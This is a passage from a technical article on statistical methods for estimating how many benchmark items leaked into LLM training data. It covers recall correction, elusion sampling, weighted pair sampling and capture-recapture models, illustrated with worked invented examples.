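Xin and NVIDIA both used the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, so their results can be roughly compared at the same similarity threshold of 0.85. NVIDIA's semantic overlap search found 61.2% and 47.4% of the planted copies. Xin instead used pairs of real training problems and benchmark problems that human reviewers had labelled. Xin's rule, which also accepted string matches, found 92% of the confirmed duplicates in the calibration data and 97% in the held-out test data.

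The real copies may have been easier to find, since many mathematics datasets repeat competition problems with small changes. But Xin's embedding search proposed only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.80, so duplicates below that level could count as misses only if string matching had proposed them. NVIDIA's planted copies include such duplicates, so NVIDIA's lower recall figure may be more accurate for heavily altered text.

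Recall also varied between Xin's two sets of real pairs. With the threshold at 0.90, the rule found 67% of the confirmed duplicates in the calibration data and 88% in the test data. Even recall measured on real duplicates in one collection can therefore differ substantially from recall in another.

The negatives differed even more. At 0.85, NVIDIA's embeddings flagged none of the 12,763 questions from other benchmarks, while Xin's rule flagged about a third of the pairs that reviewers had judged not to be contamination. Xin's pairs were harder because the earlier search had selected them for their similarity, and many were the same problem with different numbers. NVIDIA would class some of those as contamination. But real training data contains many such problems, so a test that uses only another benchmark's questions as negatives will overstate a check's precision.

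### From recall to a total

If reviewers have confirmed F flagged items and the check has recall r, the estimated number of contaminated items is F/r. In the invented benchmark, F is 60 and the true number of contaminated items is 107. With NVIDIA's recall figure of 26.3% for verbatim overlap, the estimate is 228 contaminated items, including 168 that the search missed. If a different set of planted copies gives a recall of 60%, the estimate is 100, including 40 missed.

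The choice of planted copies matters more here than sampling error. With 300 independent planted copies, a measured recall of 60% has an interval of about 54% to 66%, which corresponds to 92 to 110 contaminated items. Allowing for chance in which real items the search catches widens the range to roughly 82 to 118, still far below 228.

Low recall also makes the estimate less stable, because the auditor divides by a small number. If the search found 26.3% of the same 300 copies, the interval for recall would be about 21% to 31%, and the estimate of contaminated items would range from 192 to 281, even before allowing for chance variation in the number of real items flagged.

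The auditor must also measure recall in the same unit as the count. NVIDIA's 26.3% is the recall for single copies, but the 60 flags are benchmark items. If every contaminated item had three copies and the search found each copy independently, it would flag 60% of those items. The estimated number of contaminated items would then fall from 228 to 100, with no change in the search or the kind of copy. Copies of one item are rarely independent, so the right figure would probably be between 100 and 228.

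### Correcting for false flags

Dividing the number of flagged items by recall works only if reviewers have checked the flags and removed false positives. Otherwise, the auditor also needs the specificity, the share of clean items that the check leaves unflagged. Recall is usually called sensitivity when it is paired with specificity.

Let θ be the share of items that are contaminated, and let p be the share that the check flags. Flags come from contaminated items that the check finds and from clean items that it flags by mistake, so

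p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation for language models that grade answers. If specificity is 100%, the formula reduces to p divided by sensitivity, which is the same as dividing the flags by recall.

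The looser rule flags 160 of the 1,000 invented items and has a recall of 75%. It wrongly flags 80 of the 893 clean items, so its specificity is 91%. The estimator gives (0.16 + 0.91 − 1)/(0.75 + 0.91 − 1) = 0.106, or 106 items, which matches the true 107 apart from rounding.

Now suppose the auditor's negatives were too easy, so the measured specificity was 99%. The estimate would rise to 203 items, almost double the true number. When contamination is uncommon, most items are clean, so an error in specificity affects the estimate far more than an error in sensitivity. Here, one percentage point of error in specificity moves the estimate by about 14 items, while one point in sensitivity moves it by fewer than two. An auditor with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spend most of it on negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for dividing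 the budget to shorten the confidence interval.

The peer-review study shows that measuring specificity precisely can take many known negatives. GPT-5.4 recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a specificity of 96.8%. With only 94 negatives, the true specificity could be from about 91% to 99%. If a check with those error rates flagged 5% of a benchmark's items, the corrected estimate would be 2.1%, but it would be negative if the specificity were below 95%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* also notes that its correction assumes the same error rates across all 65,704 pairs the model labelled.

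That assumption can fail badly. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well language models judged answers to biology questions. The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen formula, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. For the judge Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another, with an interval that included zero. As J approaches zero, small errors in the measured rates produce large errors in the estimate. In a simulation comparing two models, using the judge's error rates for one model to correct both eventually gave a worse result than making no correction. An auditor who applies error rates from planted copies to a real corpus runs the same risk.

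Specificity must also be calculated per benchmark item rather than per pair of item and candidate. NVIDIA's judge flagged none of the 731 Terminal-Bench negatives, so by the rule of three its false-positive rate per pair is at most about 0.4%. But if the judge examines 24 candidates for each item and errs independently on each, a rate of 0.4% per pair would wrongly flag about 9% of clean items. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, these false positives could outnumber the real detections.

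For a benchmark of this size, reading the flagged items is usually easier than estimating specificity. A reviewer who checked all 160 flagged items would confirm 80 as contaminated. Dividing 80 by the 75% recall gives an estimate of 107 contaminated items, without any assumption about the false-positive rate.

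## Sampling what the search left unflagged

Planted copies measure how well a search finds the alterations an auditor thought of. To look for contamination of any kind, the auditor can instead run what lawyers call an elusion test. The auditor draws a random sample of the unflagged items, examines each one much more thoroughly than the search did, and scales up the number found contaminated to estimate how many the search missed.

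Lawyers sample unflagged documents when one side in a lawsuit has searched its emails for evidence and the other side doubts the result. The side that ran the search reviews a random sample from the null set, which the law firm Sidley defines as the documents that matched no search term plus the matches that reviewers judged irrelevant. In a patent dispute over cooling fans, Deal Genius had a null set of 590,706 documents, sampled 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, according to a ruling published by FindLaw. At that rate, the full null set would contain about 493 relevant documents, but because the sample turned up only two, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60 to 1,780.

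Courts have also accepted the test for plain keyword searches, which resemble overlap searches. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a ruling that found this use reasonable and proportional.

### A sample of 200 items

Suppose an auditor draws 200 of the invented benchmark's 940 unflagged items at random. For each item, the auditor uses methods the original search didn't use to retrieve several hundred of the closest texts in the corpus, then checks them for duplicates. Ten of the 200 items are contaminated, so the estimated elusion rate is 5%. This implies that the search missed about 47 items (0.05 × 940) and that its recall was about 56% (60 out of 107).

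The exact 95% binomial interval for 10 out of 200 is 2.4% to 9.0%. Across all 940 unflagged items, this means 23 to 85 missed items and a recall of about 41% to 72%. The interval is slightly too wide because it ignores that the auditor has already examined more than a fifth of the unflagged items. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compares nine ways to calculate an interval for recall and recommends one that accounts for this. The recommended method calculates how likely each possible number of missed items is, given the sample, and converts those numbers into recall. Here it gives about 44% to 69%.

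The auditor has to scale up the sampled misses before calculating recall. Adding the ten finds directly to the 60 flagged items would give a recall of 60 out of 70, or 86%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes the same error in medicine, where doctors biopsy most patients with an abnormal scan but few of the others. In the paper's invented screening programme, the raw counts suggest that the scan detects 91% of cancers, but scaling up reduces this to 57%.

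### When the sample contains few misses

In the same example, 400 patients have normal scans, and doctors biopsy 40 of them and find five cancers. If they had found two, the estimated sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%, so a single biopsy result can change the estimate by ten points or more. The benchmark estimate is steadier because it is based on ten finds, and one fewer would raise estimated recall only from 56% to 59%.

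Recall estimates also tend to be too high when the sample contains few misses. If the auditor had found five contaminated items instead of ten, the estimate would have risen by 16 points, to 72%, while finding 15 would have lowered it by only 10 points, to 46%. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25% but the average estimate is 31%. Webber points out that people evaluating their own searches have an incentive to keep the sample small, since a sample with no misses gives an estimate of perfect recall. By the rule of three, 200 clean items would show only that the elusion rate is below about 1.5%, so the search could still have missed 14 items, for a recall of 81%.

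Showing that recall is very high takes a much larger sample. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, propose a test for researchers who use software to help find the relevant papers among thousands. They sample the papers they haven't read, and stop only if the result would be improbable had they missed more relevant papers than their target allows.

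Suppose the auditor wants 95% confidence that the overlap search found at least 95% of the contaminated items. The search found 60, so it meets that target only if it missed at most three. If it missed four, the probability that a random sample of n of the 940 unflagged items would contain none of the four is about (1 − n/940)^4, which falls to 5% only when n reaches about 495. The auditor would have to examine more than half of the unflagged items and find every one clean.

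Some decisions don't need such a precise figure for recall. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes that reviewers stop once the evidence is sufficient for their decision. For a benchmark, the decision may depend on how much the missed items raise a model's score. If a model gets 90% of contaminated items right and 60% of the others, the missed items raise its score on the unflagged items by 1.5 points, with a range of 0.7 to 2.7. An auditor comparing two models ten points apart could stop sampling at that point.

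### The deep search has misses of its own

A lawyer can usually tell whether an email is relevant by reading it, but checking a benchmark item for contamination takes another search, because the evidence is in the corpus. If the deep search finds ten contaminated items in the sample but catches only 80% of them, the sample contains an estimated 12.5. The estimated number of missed items then rises to about 59, and estimated recall falls to just over 50%.

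False alarms make recall look too low instead. If the deep search wrongly marked 2% of the 190 clean items in the sample, the auditor would count 14 contaminated items and estimate a recall of 48%. This error is easy to correct, because a person can read the evidence for all 14 items. Misses are much harder to correct, because the missed duplicates lie among the millions of texts that the deep search never retrieved or that its judge rejected.

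### Sampling pairs by similarity

The auditor can estimate how many duplicates the search missed by sampling pairs of one unflagged benchmark item and one training text, but a simple random sample is useless for this. The 940 unflagged items and a corpus of ten million texts form 9.4 billion pairs, of which perhaps a few hundred are duplicates. A random sample of 10,000 pairs would almost certainly contain none, and the auditor could then conclude only, by the rule of three, that there are fewer than about 2.8 million duplicates.

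*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2017) addresses the same problem in matching database records that describe the same thing. In one example, two product catalogues had 3,381 non-matching pairs of records for every match. Marchant and Rubinstein sample more heavily where matches are likely, then correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each sampled pair in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If the auditor judges one in 20 of the pairs in some range of similarity, each duplicate found there counts as 20.

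The table illustrates this with invented results for the 9.4 billion pairs. The 95% confidence level applies to each band's upper bound separately.

| Similarity | Pairs | Pairs judged | Duplicates found | Estimated duplicates | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 100 | 210 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 million | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
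| Below 0.4 | 9.4 billion | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 28 million |

With 3,200 judgments, the auditor has a useful estimate for the top two bands. Marchant and Rubinstein found that dividing the pairs into bands and sampling each band in proportion to its size did little better than random sampling, because nearly all the sampled pairs still came from the bottom. Their method shifts sampling towards the most informative bands as labels come in, and it needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods.

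The lowest band still accounts for almost all the uncertainty. The total estimate is 140 duplicates, but a single duplicate among the 1,000 pairs judged in that band would have added 9.4 million to it. *Similarity Join Size Estimation using Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2011) describes the same difficulty with pairs that don't share a hash bucket, where true matches are so rare that the estimate becomes unreliable.

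In a 2009 evaluation of legal search systems, the organizers sampled only sparsely from the documents that no team had retrieved. For one team with an estimated recall of 78%, Webber calculated an interval of 45% to 93%. A cruder interval based on the normal distribution had an upper limit of 107%.

Many contamination audits judge nothing below a cut-off. *IronLLM* passed only pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to its judge, and Spiesberger and colleagues took their candidates only from the closest 0.1% of texts. Weighting can't correct for pairs that had no chance of selection, so these estimates cover only what lies above the cut-off. For this reason, Marchant and Rubinstein's method always gives every band at least a small chance of selection.

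A cut-off is still a sensible way to use a limited budget. In the sample that Spiesberger and colleagues took, fewer than 1% of candidates with similarities below about 0.35 were duplicates, compared with 60% to 85% of those above 0.8. But they considered about 350 million texts for each benchmark item, so even if only one in a million of the texts below the cut-off were a duplicate, each item would have about 350 more duplicates.

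Their MBPP figures also show how much the weights matter. About 40% of the pairs they sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates, so they estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. If that rate held across all 350 million texts, each item would have about 140,000 duplicates. Elsewhere they report tens to one hundred, which presumably counts only duplicates among the candidates they judged.

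It is safer to report an estimate for the well-sampled bands and a separate upper bound for the rest than to extrapolate from the upper bands to the lowest one. Webber remarks that it "requires some courage" to extend a curve from the top hundred results to the top million.

### How far down the list to look

For each item in the sample, the auditor also has to decide how many candidates to check. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for 28.4% of the Codeforces problems when they checked only the closest match, and for 75.9% when they checked the closest 100. Checking only the closest match would therefore have found at most 37% of the problems that the longer search found.

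The count was still rising at 100 candidates. The curve for MBPP was much flatter because 90% of its problems already had a duplicate as the closest match. An auditor can plot the same curve for the sampled items. If the last few dozen candidates still add contaminated items, the measured elusion rate is only a minimum.

Stopping after a long run of candidates that aren't duplicates can miss too many duplicates. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested this rule on about 20 collections of scientific papers. When they stopped after 50 irrelevant papers in a row, recall was below the 95% target in about two runs out of five.

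Part of the rise in such a curve may come from the judge's mistakes, because each extra candidate is another chance for a false positive. Spiesberger and colleagues had up to 500 candidates per problem. If a judge wrongly flagged one unrelated pair in 2,000, and its errors were independent, 22% of clean problems with 500 candidates would appear contaminated.

### Duplicates that the judge rejects

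The judge also misses duplicates that the search has retrieved. Its miss rate was 30.4% for Codeforces pairs in which the benchmark problem is a special case of the training problem, but this figure comes from only 23 problems, each judged ten times. The ten runs largely agreed, so they add little information beyond the 23 problems, and asking the same judge again would recover few of the misses. Treating the result as seven misses out of 23 gives a 95% interval of about 13% to 53%.

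How much this matters depends on how many duplicates each item has. If every contaminated item in the sample of 200 had one duplicate of this kind, the ten items found would imply about 14 in total, and the overlap search's estimated recall would fall from 56% to 47%. If each had three and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would miss all three only 3% of the time.

The auditor can measure these errors by having people read a sample of the pairs that the judge rejected, which amounts to an elusion test on the judge. The judge had labeled more than half of the missed Codeforces pairs "related", meaning that the two problems share a technique or insight, and very few "unrelated". Sampling the "related" pairs more heavily would therefore find more of the misses for the same amount of reading, and weighting the results would correct for the uneven sampling.

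A worked example from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, shows how skipping this step can inflate the recall estimate. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant, and a sample of the unreviewed documents suggests that 80,000 relevant ones remain, which puts recall at 76%. Rechecking the documents that reviewers had already read lowers the estimate to roughly 40%, mainly because they had wrongly rejected many relevant ones.

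### Searching only part of the corpus

Even a perfect judge can't find duplicates in data that the auditor didn't search. If the auditor searches a random fraction f of the corpus, each duplicate turns up with probability f, so the chance of finding at least one of k scattered duplicates is again

1 − (1 − f)^k.

A 1% sample, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues took of Olmo 3's pretraining data, has a 1% chance of containing a duplicate of an item that has only one in the full corpus. The chance of containing at least one is about 39% for an item with 50 duplicates and reaches 95% only at about 300. An item with no match in the sample may therefore still have hundreds of duplicates in the full corpus. The chances are lower if the duplicates cluster in a few documents.

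If the deep search of the 200 items had covered only 1% of the corpus, and every contaminated item had 50 duplicates, finding ten contaminated items would imply that about 25 of the 200 were contaminated. The estimated number of missed items would rise from 47 to 119, and the overlap search's recall would fall to 34%.

The auditor can correct for this by multiplying by 100 when counting pairs, but not when counting items. Suppose a corpus contains 50 duplicates of each of 100 items, or 5,000 pairs. A 1% sample will contain about 50 of those pairs, belonging to about 39 different items. Multiplying by 100 gives the right number of pairs, but it gives 3,900 contaminated items instead of 100. To estimate the number of items, the auditor needs to know how many duplicates each one has, and the sample gives little information about items with only a few.

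## Capture-recapture with two or more detectors

An elusion test requires a deep search for every item in the sample. Capture-recapture instead runs a second detector over the whole benchmark and uses the overlap between the two sets of finds to estimate how many contaminated items both detectors missed. The method comes from ecology. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces it to Petersen, who estimated the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord in 1896, and to Lincoln, who used it to count waterfowl in 1930. A biologist marks the animals in a first catch, releases them and later makes a second catch. If half the animals in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably took about half the population.

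### The estimate from two detectors

Suppose N items are contaminated. The first detector finds n1 of them, the second finds n2, and m items are on both lists. If the second detector is equally likely to find an item whether or not the first did, the first detector's share of the second's finds should be close to its share of all contaminated items:

m/n2 ≈ n1/N.

Solving for N gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate,

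N ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

In the invented benchmark, the overlap search found 60 contaminated items. Suppose the auditor also runs an embedding search with an LLM judge, and reviewers confirm 90 of the items it flags, including 45 of the first 60. The estimate is 60 × 90 / 45 = 120 contaminated items. Together the two detectors found 105 different items (60 + 90 − 45), so both would have missed 15, and the overlap search's recall would be 50%.

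The auditor can calculate that recall without knowing the total. It is m/n2, the share of the second detector's finds that the first also found (45 out of 90). Spiesberger and colleagues reported the same kind of share for published cleaning methods, so treating their percentages as recall for all duplicates requires the assumptions of capture-recapture.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is infinite if the lists share nothing, and it tends to be too high when they share only a few items. Chapman proposed a correction in 1951. To derive it, treat the second detector's finds as a random draw of n2 items from the N contaminated ones. Let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability that exactly m of the drawn items are on the first list is

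C(n1, m) × C(N − n1, n2 − m) / C(N, n2).

The average of 1/(m + 1) follows from the identity C(n1, m)/(m + 1) = C(n1 + 1, m + 1)/(n1 + 1). With this substitution, the sum over all values of m counts the ways to choose n2 + 1 things from N + 1, and the average comes to (N + 1)/((n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)). It follows that

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

equals N on average. This is exact if n1 + n2 is at least N. Otherwise the sum leaves out the draws that would correspond to m = −1, and the estimate is slightly too low on average.

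For the invented benchmark, Chapman's estimate is 119.7, almost the same as before. The usual formula for its variance is

(n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)(n1 − m)(n2 − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)),

which gives a standard deviation of 6.1. The 95% interval is about 108 to 132 contaminated items, or a recall of 45% to 56%. This interval is much narrower than the one from sampling 200 unflagged items, but it allows only for chance and not for any error in the assumptions.

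When two lists share few items, even the size of the chance error is uncertain. Webster and Kemp give the example of lists of 323 and 101 men with only three in common. Chapman's estimate of the total is 8,261, with a standard deviation of 3,599. Webster and Kemp instead average over all values of N that could have produced the lists, starting from a nearly flat prior, and get 11,014, with a standard deviation of 7,638. For the invented benchmark, with 45 shared items, their formula gives 16.4 hidden items, compared with Chapman's 14.7.

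### What has to be true

The estimate rests on five assumptions, each of which an audit can easily violate:

- The population is closed, so both detectors look for the same kind of contamination in the same corpus. If one searches the pretraining data and the other the post-training data, they will share few finds and the estimate will be too high. The definition must also match. Suppose 20 of the 45 items that only the second detector found have no duplicate except a different problem with the same algorithm. Under a narrower definition, n2 falls to 70 and the estimate to 93.
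- The auditor recognizes when both detectors have found the same thing. This is easy for benchmark items, which have fixed identifiers, but harder for pairs, because one search may return a short chunk and another the whole page. Failing to recognize five of the 45 shared finds would raise the estimate from 120 to 135.
- Neither list contains false positives. If reviewers had wrongly confirmed nine more items that only the second detector flagged, the estimate would be 132.
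- The detectors work independently, so a find by one doesn't affect the other's chance of finding the same item. Weerawardhena and colleagues broke this rule by discarding the closest embedding matches, which removes shared finds and would make a capture-recapture estimate too high.
- Every contaminated item is equally easy to find. This is the least realistic assumption for benchmark contamination, since some items have verbatim copies in the corpus and others have only translations.

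The last assumption is stricter than necessary. Let p1 and p2 be the two detectors' chances of finding a particular item, and suppose the detectors are independent for each item. The expected number of shared finds is N times the average of p1 × p2, which equals the product of the two averages plus the covariance of p1 and p2. The estimate is therefore close to

N × (average p1 × average p2) / (average p1 × average p2 + covariance).

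If the same items are easy for both detectors to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. If items that are easy for one detector to find are hard for the other, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. If either detector has the same chance of finding every item, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right, even if the other detector's chance varies from item to item.

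### Shared blind spots

Suppose a benchmark has 200 contaminated items. The corpus contains near-verbatim copies of 100 of them and only rewritten versions of the other 100. A string search finds each copied item with probability 0.95 and each rewritten item with probability 0.02. For an embedding search, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.60. The table gives the average results if the two searches are independent within each group.

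| | Near-verbatim | Rewritten | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| String search finds | 95 | 2 | 97 |
| Embedding search finds | 98 | 60 | 158 |
| Both find | 93.1 | 1.2 | 94.3 |
| Neither finds | 0.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 |
| Lincoln-Petersen estimate | 100 | 100 | 162 |

The combined estimate is 162 items, and the searches together have found about 161. An auditor would conclude that the searches had missed one or two items, when they had missed 39. The auditor would also estimate the string search's recall at 60%, when it is 48.5%.

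Estimating each group separately and adding the results gives the right total of 200. But the estimate for rewritten items depends on how many of them both searches find, which averages 1.2. If the string search finds two rewritten items and the embedding search finds 60, the estimate is 120 if they share one item, 60 if they share two, and infinite if they share none. In about 30% of audits, the searches would share no rewritten items. Chapman's formula keeps the estimate finite, but it would still give 182, about 91 or 60 for zero, one or two shared items.

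The auditor also has to know which differences between items affect how easily they are found. Even if every duplicate is equally hard to find, items with more duplicates are easier to find. Suppose 100 items have one duplicate each and another 100 have 20 each. One detector finds each duplicate with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.2, all independently. The first detector then flags 10% of the items with one duplicate and 88% of those with 20, and the second flags 20% and 99%. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is about 131 items instead of 200. A test of what the trained model has memorized could serve as another detector without retrieving the text from the corpus. But models tend to memorize items with many copies more easily, so the test would probably share this bias.

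Using the same LLM judge to confirm both lists creates another shared blind spot. If the judge rejects every training problem that is more general than the benchmark problem, benchmark items with only that kind of duplicate will appear on neither list, and the estimate will miss them.

### Varying the dependence

An auditor who suspects dependence can check how much it would change the result. The usual measure of dependence is the odds ratio, which is the odds that the second detector finds an item the first found, divided by the odds that it finds an item the first missed. In the invented benchmark, the second detector found 45 of the first detector's items and missed 15, so the first odds are 45/15, or 3. It also found 45 items that the first missed. If both missed x items, the second odds are 45/x, and the odds ratio is 3 ÷ (45/x), or x/15. The number of hidden items is therefore 15 times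 the odds ratio.

| Odds ratio | Items both missed | Total contaminated | Recall of the overlap search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2 | 107 | 56% |
| 1 (independent) | 15 | 120 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 135 | 44% |
| 5 | 75 | 180 | 33% |
| 10 | 150 | 255 | 24% |

In the first row, the benchmark's true total is 107. To find 105 of those items with only 45 in common, the detectors must complement each other. For example, the string search might find questions quoted inside long pages while the embedding search finds rewritten versions. The estimate of 120 is then too high. The estimate can't fall below the number of items found, so when the detectors have found nearly everything, any large error will be an overestimate.

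Mixing easy and hard items can by itself produce an odds ratio well above 5. In the example with near-verbatim and rewritten items, the combined odds ratio is about 22, even though the searches are independent within each group.

### A test on known duplicates

Published contamination audits that use capture-recapture are hard to find, but Spiesberger and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 show how the method would perform with two string searches. Of the 1,150 confirmed Codeforces pairs, 50-character matching removed 75 (6.52%), 13-gram matching removed 70 (6.09%), and all tested methods together removed 125 (10.87%).

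The number of pairs that both string searches removed isn't given, but it must be at least 75 + 70 − 125 = 20, or 1.74%, because the two searches together can't have removed more than the 125 pairs that all the methods combined removed. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate falls as the overlap grows, so it is at most 75 × 70 / 20, or about 262 pairs, which is 23% of the pairs known to exist. If the 13-gram search found nothing that the 50-character search missed, the estimate would be only 75 pairs.

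Using the Olmo team's own cleaning pipeline instead changes little. Combining it with 50-character matching gives an estimate of at most 26% of the known pairs, and combining it with 13-gram matching gives at most 34%. For MBPP, the published shares are too small to give a minimum overlap.

Both string searches miss nearly everything that shares little wording with the benchmark, so their overlap provides almost no information about how much of it exists. The odds ratio between 50-character and 13-gram matching is at least 7.5 for these pairs. A string search and an embedding search might be much less dependent on each other. The total also depends on the definition of contamination, since 63% of the pairs are different problems that use the same algorithm. If only near-verbatim copies and paraphrases counted, about 290 of the pairs would remain, and a count of 262 would be much closer to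 the total.

### Three or more detectors

A third detector can reveal dependence between the first two. Suppose that on another benchmark the first two again find 60 and 90 items, with 45 in common, and a third finds 55, including five that neither of the others found.

| Detectors that found the item | Items |
|---|---|
| All three | 30 |
| First and second only | 15 |
| First and third only | 5 |
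| Second and third only | 15 |
| First only | 10 |
| Second only | 30 |
| Third only | 5 |
| None | unknown |

Together, the detectors found 110 different items. The Lincoln-Petersen formula gives an estimated total of 120 for the first and second detectors, 110 for the second and third, and 94 for the first and third. The last estimate is lower than the number of items already found, which suggests that those two detectors tend to find the same items.

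A log-linear model can account for this dependence. In this model, the logarithm of each expected count is the sum of a baseline term, a term for each detector, a term for each pair of detectors and a term for all three together. That makes eight terms, but the auditor has only seven counts. The usual solution is to set the three-way term to zero, which assumes that the odds ratio between the first two detectors is the same whether or not the third found the item.

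Among the items that the third detector found, all four counts are known, so the odds ratio between the first two detectors is (30 × 5)/(5 × 15) = 2. Among the items it missed, the odds ratio is 15x/(10 × 30), where x is the number that no detector found. If this ratio is also 2, then x = 40 and the total is 150 contaminated items.

This estimate is sensitive to small counts. Each item that only the third detector found adds eight to the estimate of hidden items, so two more such finds would raise it from 40 to 56. An auditor can get a steadier estimate by leaving out some of the pair terms, but the simpler model may be wrong. With no pair terms, the model treats all three detectors as independent and estimates only seven hidden items. That model fits the seven known counts poorly, so a standard test would reject it.

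Anne Chao proposed a lower bound that avoids modelling how detectability varies between items. Let f1 be the number of items that exactly one detector found and f2 the number that exactly two found. With T detectors, the number of hidden items is at least about

((T − 1)/T) × f1² / (2 × f2).

The derivation of this bound assumes that every detector has the same chance p of finding a given item, but that p varies between items. Let A be the average of (1 − p)^T, B the average of p(1 − p)^(T−1), and D the average of p²(1 − p)^(T−2). The expected number of hidden items is N × A, and the expected values of f1 and f2 are N × T × B and N × T(T − 1)/2 × D. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, B² is at most A × D, and substituting the expected counts for the averages gives the bound. In the example, f1 is 45 and f2 is 35, so the bound is about 19 hidden items.

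The bound can fail if some detectors are stronger than others, which is likely when one is a string search and another uses an LLM. For the two detectors on the main invented benchmark, the bound is 20 hidden items, while assuming independence gives 15 and the true number is 2.

Another method, the jackknife, estimates the number of hidden items from the number found only once, f1. Its simplest version adds (T − 1)/T times f1, or 30 items here. The same three lists therefore give four quite different estimates.

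| Method | Estimated hidden items |
|---|---|
| Independent detectors, equally detectable items | 7 |
| Chao's lower bound | 19 |
| Simple jackknife | 30 |
| Log-linear model with all pair terms | 40 |

Latent-class models account more directly for detectors' tendency to miss the same items. They assume that contaminated items belong to a few classes and that the detectors are independent within each class, as in the example with near-verbatim and rewritten items. The model estimates each class's size and detection rates from which detectors found each item, so the auditor doesn't have to assign items to classes.

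A model with two classes and three detectors has seven unknowns: the relative size of the classes and six detection rates. But the seven counts provide only six independent proportions, since the proportions must add up to 100%. Four detectors provide 14 independent proportions for nine unknowns. In general, *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that a model with J classes needs at least 2J detectors for the data to determine the hidden count. Treating near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations as three classes would therefore require six detectors. Adding several string searches with different settings would bring the number to six but violate the assumption that detectors are independent within a class.

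### Why the data can't settle the hidden count

More data reduces chance error, but it can't show whether the hidden items follow the same pattern as the ones already found. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, argues that reasonable models can predict essentially identical observations from populations of very different sizes. Link (2004), in *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models*, gives an example with two models of five rounds of trapping. The animals' chances of capture follow a beta distribution in one model and a logit-normal distribution in the other, meaning the logarithm of the odds of capture follows a bell curve. The table shows the expected results per 100 animals caught at least once.

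| Times caught | Logit-normal model | Beta model |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| Twice | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Three times | 16.5 | 16.6 |
| Four times | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Five times | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Never | 83 | 156 |

Only an enormous sample could distinguish the two models. But if the rounds were five detectors searching a benchmark, their combined recall would be 55% under one model and 39% under the other.

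Excluding the animals that are almost impossible to catch doesn't solve the problem. In another of Link's examples, with six rounds, every animal has at least a 5% chance of being caught at least once. The two models predict exactly the same observations, but one implies 15 unseen animals for every 100 seen and the other 22. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, show that if the analyst assumes no particular distribution, the estimate of the undetected share settles on a lower bound as the data grow.

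Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues use the term "identifying assumption" for the assumption that links observed counts to hidden ones. With two detectors, the usual assumption is that they are independent. With three, it is often that the odds ratios in the log-linear model are equal. With four, the corresponding assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, which are hard to judge from knowledge of the detectors. Adding a detector therefore provides more data but can make the assumption harder to defend.

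They illustrate the problem with four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which together contain 4,400 people. If two of the lists, both compiled from refugee interviews, are independent, the estimated death toll is 9,691. If instead the four-way term in a log-linear model is zero, the estimate is 16,941. The authors consider the first assumption more plausible because the two organizations interviewed in similar places and didn't try to seek out or avoid each other's witnesses.

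Even that estimate would rise to 12,942 if the two lists were modestly dependent, with an odds ratio of about 1.4. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for a range of plausible odds ratios, and reporting no estimate if researchers cannot justify any identifying assumption.

### Results where the truth was known

Software engineers have tested capture-recapture on documents whose errors they already knew, treating each inspector as a detector and each defect as an item to find. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used NASA software professionals' inspections of eight versions of requirements documents. Each version had 15 to 29 known defects and six to eight inspectors, who worked separately. The researchers compared the estimate from every possible team of a given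 size with the true number of defects.

The estimates were usually too low. For the model that corresponds to Lincoln-Petersen, the median error was −45% with two inspectors and −34% with three. For a document with 20 defects, a typical two-inspector estimate would be 11. With fewer than four inspectors, no model met the researchers' standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme outliers. Chao's estimators had smaller median errors but occasionally produced very large overestimates.

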